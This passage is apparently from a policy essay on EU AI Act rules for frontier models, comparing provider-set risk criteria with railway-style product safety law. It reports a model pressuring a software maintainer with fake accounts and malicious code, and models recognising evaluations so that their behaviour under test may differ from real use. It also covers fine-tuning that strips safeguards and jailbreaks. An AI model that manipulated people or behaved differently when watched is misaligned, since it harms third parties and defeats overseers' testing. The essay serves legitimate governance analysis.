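Company B may have to answer for behaviour that it can neither explain nor change. Article 53(1)(b) therefore requires company A to give firms that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes the tasks the model is meant for, acceptable uses, the format of inputs and outputs, technical instructions and, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data.

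Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that this ensures firms like company B receive what they need for their own risk management. That seems too optimistic. Teichmann compares the required information to a model card, a standard summary that can show how well a model performs for different groups of people. But the information required by Annex XII does not include any test results, by group or otherwise. Company A has to document its evaluations in detail for the AI Office, but not for company B.

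The 2026 amendment improves company B's position. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply fully. The article now expressly mentions suppliers of AI models, and a breach carries the same maximum fine as other breaches of the high-risk rules. But a firm with 20 employees lacks the bargaining power to negotiate with a frontier AI company, so it will probably have to accept standard terms. If those terms are inadequate, an authority will have to decide whether company A broke the law or company B signed a bad contract.

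Even with full documentation, no one could predict everything an agent does. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know. They describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A recruitment agent could likewise pass company B's tests and then behave differently with a supermarket's applicants. Only the supermarket might notice the difference, and it may not know what to look for.

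#### When company B becomes a model provider

Company B may also train the model further on past job interviews. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a firm can become the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

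Company B will fall far below the threshold. Suppose company A used 6 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10^25. If the model has 100 billion parameters and company B trains it on 100 million tokens, the same rule of thumb gives 6 × 10^19 operations, about three millionths of the threshold. Yet even a short training run can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

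The threshold is only a presumption, and the Commission says it decides case by case. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that the guidelines are not binding but form the basis for enforcement, so in practice company B could weaken a safeguard against cyberattacks without having to assess systemic risk. Company A would still have to consider how customers might modify its model, and could restrict the training it allows. This closes the gap only if the model stays on company A's servers, because anyone can change a model that is available to download.

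The high threshold sensibly spares thousands of small firms from writing Frameworks and Model Reports for minor adjustments. But computing power is a poor guide to which changes are dangerous, because removing a safeguard takes much less of it than creating a new capability. A test of whether the safeguards still work would catch the dangerous changes without burdening every firm that fine-tunes a model.

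Under Article 25(1), a supermarket chain that used company A's ordinary chat assistant to rank job applicants would change the assistant's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system, so it would have to meet Article 9 itself. Company A would normally have to help, but the amended Article 25(2) exempts it if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. Such a sentence in the terms of use could leave the supermarket responsible for a product whose documentation it has no right to see.

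The supermarket must answer to an authority, so this is not an accountability gap under the definition. Holding the supermarket responsible is also partly fair, since it ignored the terms. But an authority that fines the supermarket will learn little about why the assistant ranked people as it did.

#### Which authority is responsible

A national authority supervises company B's agent, and the AI Office supervises company A's model. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office would take over supervision of the agent if company A bought company B, or if the agent became part of a very large online platform, such as a professional network. The supermarket chain would remain under national supervision in either case.

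The split lets both companies delay an investigation. Company B can tell the national authority that the explanation lies in the model, and company A can reply that its model is a matter for the AI Office. But under the Act, a national authority that cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about a model can ask the AI Office to obtain it, and the AI Office must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days.

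This procedure should work for a single biased agent. It is less suited to errors shared by several products, because an investigation starts with one system and the authority may have no reason to suspect the others. National equality bodies could notice a pattern in complaints, and the 2026 amendment lets them obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. But company A's Model Report goes to the AI Office, and it might not mention discrimination.

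## Which approach suits frontier models

Lawmakers could close many of these gaps by widening the scope of either set of rules, but that would not settle who should decide how much risk from a frontier model is acceptable. Product-safety law can give part of that decision to people outside the company, while the Code of Practice leaves it with the provider.

### The case for product safety

The argument for treating frontier models like other dangerous products has three premises:

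1. The public bears the risk, so every company that imposes it should have to meet the same yardstick.
2. A shared yardstick makes products comparable. A regulator can see which model is riskier, and a company that spends more on safety can prove it.
3. Nobody should be the judge in their own cause. A company that earns money from a release should not have the last word on whether the release is safe enough.

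Someone other than the provider should therefore set the acceptable level of risk and check that the model meets it. Article 9 achieves only part of this, because the draft risk management standard lets the provider set the level. So the argument supports the product safety approach used for trains or electrical equipment more than it supports the current high-risk rules.

It also relies on four conditions: the maker states a purpose, engineers know the main hazards, the field has settled practices, and the product behaves the same way in tests as in use. Trains largely meet these conditions.

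### Purpose, hazards and settled practice

Manufacturers can use a product's stated purpose to decide what to test, but a frontier model doesn't have one. The Code therefore starts from harms instead of uses. This is tolerable for the four specified risks, but a list of harms doesn't describe normal operating conditions, without which a failure rate has no clear meaning.

Developers know the broad categories of harm, but often not how a harm will come about. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, which AISI (2026) later investigated, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. The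 Code already covers loss of control, so the category was familiar. Yet an engineer listing hazards for that test could easily have left out an attack on an uninvolved maintainer, in which case there would have been no acceptance criterion for it.

Practice is also changing too quickly to serve as a fixed yardstick. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August records that the company has changed its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. Carey gives an example from fisheries of lawmakers turning uncertain science into a rule. EU limits on the mesh size of nets assumed that fish stocks would survive if small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned this, because removing the large fish leaves a poorer genetic stock to breed from. A biological threshold written into a standard in 2026 could also become outdated.

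However, some testing practices are settled enough to standardise. Few would dispute that 400 tasks give a more precise score than 100, or that testers should state how many attempts they allowed.

### When the model recognises the test

Frontier models, unlike lifts, can increasingly tell a test from real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. In 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure.

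The 96% figure does not show that considering the possibility of a test changed the model's behaviour, or that the model concluded it was being tested. If the model considered that possibility just as often in ordinary use, its behaviour in tests might still be a fair guide to its behaviour there.

Other findings make that less likely. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that older models were close to chance at telling AISI's realistic scenarios from real use. In AISI tests that included a newer model, Mythos Preview, every model could reliably tell the two apart when asked.

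There is less evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. The auditors used tools that read the model's internal activity, and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

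If testers run 1,000 scenarios that represent real use and the model never sabotages its task, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of sabotage is below about 0.3%. But if the model identified 960 of the scenarios as possible tests, only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. At the same confidence level, 40 clean runs rule out only rates above about 7%. The model would easily meet a 1% pass mark if all 1,000 runs counted, but 40 runs are too few to confirm a rate that low.

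Capability tests are less affected when a model suspects it is being tested. A model that solves a hacking task has shown that it can, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model may have held back.

Both approaches depend on tests, so evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, weakens both. It probably weakens the product-safety approach more, because a shared standard needs a common test. Once testers publish that test, it can end up in developers' training data, and models can learn to recognise it. A company that writes its own scenarios can change them for every model.

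Product regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. EU law now requires tests on the road as well. For a frontier model, the equivalent is to monitor real use, which the provider can do far more easily than a testing laboratory. Outsiders could do more if they had better access. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates frontier models, argues that external evaluators need to see inside a model to detect awareness of being tested that does not appear in the text it produces.

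### The case for criteria set by the provider

The first argument for the Code's approach is that the company knows its own model well. Company A trained the model, can examine its internal activity and sees how customers use it. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) accept in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of experts in Oxford, that AI companies are well placed to manage risk because they have the expertise and are closest to the technology.

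The other premise is that providers can update criteria faster than standards bodies can. A company can revise a threshold in weeks, whereas the EU's risk management standard will have taken nearly four years from the first request even if it appears on time. If whoever sets a criterion must understand the model and keep up with its successors, only the provider can set it.

The argument conflates estimating how much a model would help an attacker with deciding how much extra danger the public should tolerate. Company A's knowledge makes it the right party to make the estimate but doesn't help with the decision, which Caputo and colleagues would leave to public deliberation and governments. They also expect the commercial pressure to cut corners to be worst for the most capable models, which pose the greatest risk and are the ones the Code's safety chapter covers. Being able to change criteria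 quickly doesn't remove this conflict of interest, since a company can loosen a criterion as quickly as it can tighten one.

Because companies describe their risk thresholds in different terms, the AI Office also cannot calculate the total risk. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the risk from all AI companies together, while most of the debate is about one company at a time. Suppose each of ten providers accepts a 0.5% chance per year that its model causes a severe incident. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is nearly 5% a year. Nobody has had to defend that combined risk, even though each provider may have a decent argument for its own 0.5%.

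Carey traces this delegation back to the Act, which turned legislators' uncertainty about frontier models into the legal category of systemic risk. The tests for systemic risk, computing power and comparison with the most advanced models, are both backward-looking, and neither establishes which harms the law should prevent or how much harm is acceptable. The Act postpones that decision and leaves it to the Code, and through the Code to the companies that create the risk. Carey expects those companies to concentrate on risks they can measure, at the expense of fundamental rights.

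The Code's limited treatment of discrimination supports that prediction. But Carey also calls the Act's thresholds "empty", a criticism that fits the Act better than the Code, which names four risks and requires measurable tiers for them. Carey does not want to leave these models unregulated, and no wording could have removed the uncertainty. The legislators could, however, choose who would have to act on it, and they chose the party with the most knowledge and the most to gain.

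### Making the choices visible

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, would leave many of these choices with providers but bring them into the open. Lena's concern is that value judgements pass as technical method. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could do the task but was unwilling. This is cautious, but it rests on a value judgement that overestimating the model's abilities is better than underestimating them.

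Such a choice can determine whether a model can be released without stronger safeguards. Suppose that company A's model, which scored 38% on the 400 hacking tasks, refused another 30 of them. If company A counts refusals as failures, adding a margin of 5 points gives 43%, which is below the 50% tier. If it counts them as successes, the score is 45.5% and the same margin brings it to 50.5%, so the model needs stronger safeguards.

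Martino Lena gives two further examples. OpenAI released Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release, and a few days later its chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Both decisions may be defensible, but better science would not have settled either one.

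Under the proposal, the AI Office would keep a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where such judgements arise. Providers would record their decision at each point and the principles behind it. The AI Office would not prescribe these decisions, but it could compare them and ask a provider whose decisions differ markedly from the others' to explain them. Martino Lena considers fixed safety standards too optimistic at the current pace of development.

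The idea is easy to implement, and the drafters could add it to the next revision of the Code. If the list included safety margins, it would expose a company that chose its margin after seeing the score. However, disclosure does little when every provider makes the same convenient choice, because no provider stands out. It also leaves the acceptable level of risk unchanged.

### How EU railway law accepts a risk

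Railway law combines a company's own assessment with levels that the company did not choose. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) applies when a railway company, a manufacturer or another "proposer" wants to change the railway system. If the change is significant for safety, the proposer has to show that the risk of each hazard is acceptable by at least one of three routes:

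1. **Recognised rules.** If widely recognised rules control the hazard, its risk counts as acceptable. The regulation calls them "codes of practice", but they are unrelated to the AI Code.
2. **A reference system.** The proposer compares the new system with a similar one that has proved acceptably safe in use, works under similar conditions and would still qualify for approval today.
3. **Explicit estimation.** The proposer estimates the risk and compares it with criteria derived from or based on EU law or national rules.

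The proposer chooses one of the three routes, and the assessor may not impose another. But the proposer cannot simply set its own acceptable level of risk on any of them. Experts may set aside hazards whose risk is so small that a further measure would be unreasonable, as long as their combined risk stays below a defined share of the overall risk. This at least partly addresses the problem of many small risks, for which Article 9 and the Code have no method.

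*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) added numerical targets to the third route for electronic systems. If a failure could directly cause an accident that typically affects many people and kills more than one, the target is at most one failure in a billion operating hours (10^-9 per hour). If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the target is at most one failure in ten million hours (10^-7 per hour). A proposer that meets the target does not have to reduce the failure rate further, whereas Article 9 sets no such stopping point. The targets apply to particular functions, such as a brake command, and the amendment forbids using them as overall targets for a country's railway.

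An independent body must assess how the proposer carried out the process and its results. This assessor normally needs accreditation or official recognition, but the proposer usually appoints it, and it may belong to the proposer's organisation. The proposer may disagree with the assessor's report but must justify and document the disagreement. The proposer then declares in writing that it has controlled all identified risks to an acceptable level.

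The assessor therefore has no absolute veto, much like an outside evaluator under the Code. The Code's evaluators test the model, whereas a railway assessor also reviews the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the decision.

AI companies have begun to commission reviews of their reasoning, but they set the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of Anthropic's August report for the evaluator METR. The reviewers relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It redacted nothing, and their conclusions did not change. The reviewers expect different terms in future. Accreditation would make a reviewer's standing depend less on the company under review.

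### Which parts transfer to AI

| Railway rule | Application to company A's model | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria come from law | A public authority sets the 50% tier, or another one | A political decision |
| Recent small changes count together | Ten one-point rises in the hacking score count as one ten-point rise | Earlier test scores |
| Minor changes in assumptions must not greatly change the result | Company A cannot rely on a margin that only one way of combining errors supports | The calculations |
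| An accredited assessor reviews process and result | An outsider checks the tier, the margin and the reasons for release | Trained assessors with access |
| Recognised rules settle a risk | Good practice settles parts of testing and security | Consensus, which exists only in part |
| A reference system has proved safe in use | An older model serves as the benchmark | A record of safe use at similar capability |
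| Numeric targets for failures | An authority caps how often a safeguard may fail | Failure data |

The first four rows of the table require no failure data. Under the railway rules, the proposer must consider together all recent safety-related changes that it had individually judged insignificant. Counting small changes to models in the same way would fix the weakness in the Code's shortcut for models similar to an earlier one.

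The reference route is harder to apply to new frontier models, which usually matter because they can do things their predecessors could not. A few months without a known disaster are also weak evidence that the older model is safe, especially if few people have tried to misuse it.

Numeric targets transfer worst to frontier models. Even on railways, nobody confirms a rate of 10^-9 failures per hour by observation alone. Confirming it with 95% confidence would require a system to run for about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without failing. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components. Jovicic (2017) works through cases such as a locomotive's emergency brake and a detector for overheated axle bearings in *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems*. The methods include fault trees, which are diagrams of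 how component failures combine. For example, if a command fails only when two independent channels fail in the same hour, and each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, the command fails once in ten billion hours.

Company A could attempt the same calculation for its safeguards. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and a separate monitor misses 1% of those that get through. If their errors are independent, one dangerous request in 10,000 succeeds. If the same trick defeats both, one in 100 succeeds. Engineers look for such common causes in railway equipment too, and Jovicic includes them in the analysis of paired detectors. Unlike axle bearings, however, attackers search for tricks that defeat both safeguards.

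The railway amendment requires safety and quality processes, as well as the numeric target, to control "systematic" failures, which recur whenever a particular combination of inputs or conditions arises. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, fits this description closely, because anyone who copies it may succeed again. Copying the railway targets would therefore leave much of the misuse problem to be handled through processes, as it already is under the Code.

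The certification method of Levy and Perl has similar limits, because it excludes malicious attacks. Their braking example divides the aviation target of 10^-9 into budgets for glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise. They combine results from many images using a statistical bound called Hoeffding's inequality. With that bound alone, an error margin of 10^-9 at 99% confidence would require about 2 × 10^18 images. This method is practical for less demanding targets, but not for the aviation target.

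For biological attacks and loss of control, more basic data are missing. An authority would need to know how many people try to misuse a model, how many succeed and how much harm follows, or how often a model escapes control in real use. There are too few cases to calculate any of these rates, and waiting for enough would mean letting serious harm occur.

### Standards, common tiers or a regulator's threshold

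Harmonised standards for general-purpose models, which Article 55 already provides for, would bring the first railway route to AI. They would suit the settled parts of testing, such as sample sizes, the tools testers give a model and how they report refusals. Acceptable risk levels would be much harder to standardise, because standards bodies work slowly and thresholds change quickly. Carey adds that the companies whose models create the risk also help to write the standards. Limiting a standard to methods would avoid the worst of these problems, because the AI Office could accept company A's measurements and still dispute its risk tier.

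Industry-wide tiers could arrive sooner. Caputo and colleagues want a "gold standard" for tiers because companies' approaches differ too much for anyone to see the overall risk. Ideally, each tier would represent a given probability of a given harm. Where that is impossible, they would define tiers by a set of harmful scenarios, and by capabilities only where scenarios fail too. They would also base the safety margin on the measurement error and widen it at higher tiers, which would give company A a firmer basis for choosing between 5 and 15 points.

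Companies can measure risk on a common scale without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. They could report their models against the same tiers of biological risk and still add safeguards at different points, and the AI Office could then see which companies act later than the rest. But if the companies also agreed among themselves on the acceptable level, they would be judging their own conduct as a group, and the most reluctant company would strongly influence the result.

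Having a regulator set the threshold would remove that conflict of interest. The regulator could set a risk budget, fixing the acceptable risk and letting the company choose the cheapest safeguards that achieve it, or it could prescribe safeguards for each tier. According to the Oxford memo, prescription has merit while the science is at an early stage, and protection against model theft may be worth requiring whatever it costs. A risk budget gives companies a reason to improve their safeguards, but it only works if someone can measure how much risk each safeguard removes.

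Cyberattacks are the most promising risk for which to start using probabilities. Caputo and colleagues note that there is a baseline of ordinary attacks, that systems for reporting incidents exist, and that minor harms have a good chance of appearing before major ones. For biological weapons, a regulator could for now set little more than a capability threshold, such as how much a model may help a novice before stronger safeguards become compulsory. The regulator would have to keep the test tasks secret, replace them regularly, and review the threshold often enough to avoid repeating the mistake with the fishing nets.

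A regulator also has to be able to check the result. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies, according to Martino Lena. On 16 November 2026, the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group called for more European capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. Their statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, also recommends stronger testing and safeguards for uses that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse. Publishing a model's weights is clearly hard to reverse, because nobody can recall the copies. An authority would therefore have to set the threshold and check the model before the release, whereas most of the AI Office's present powers take effect afterwards.
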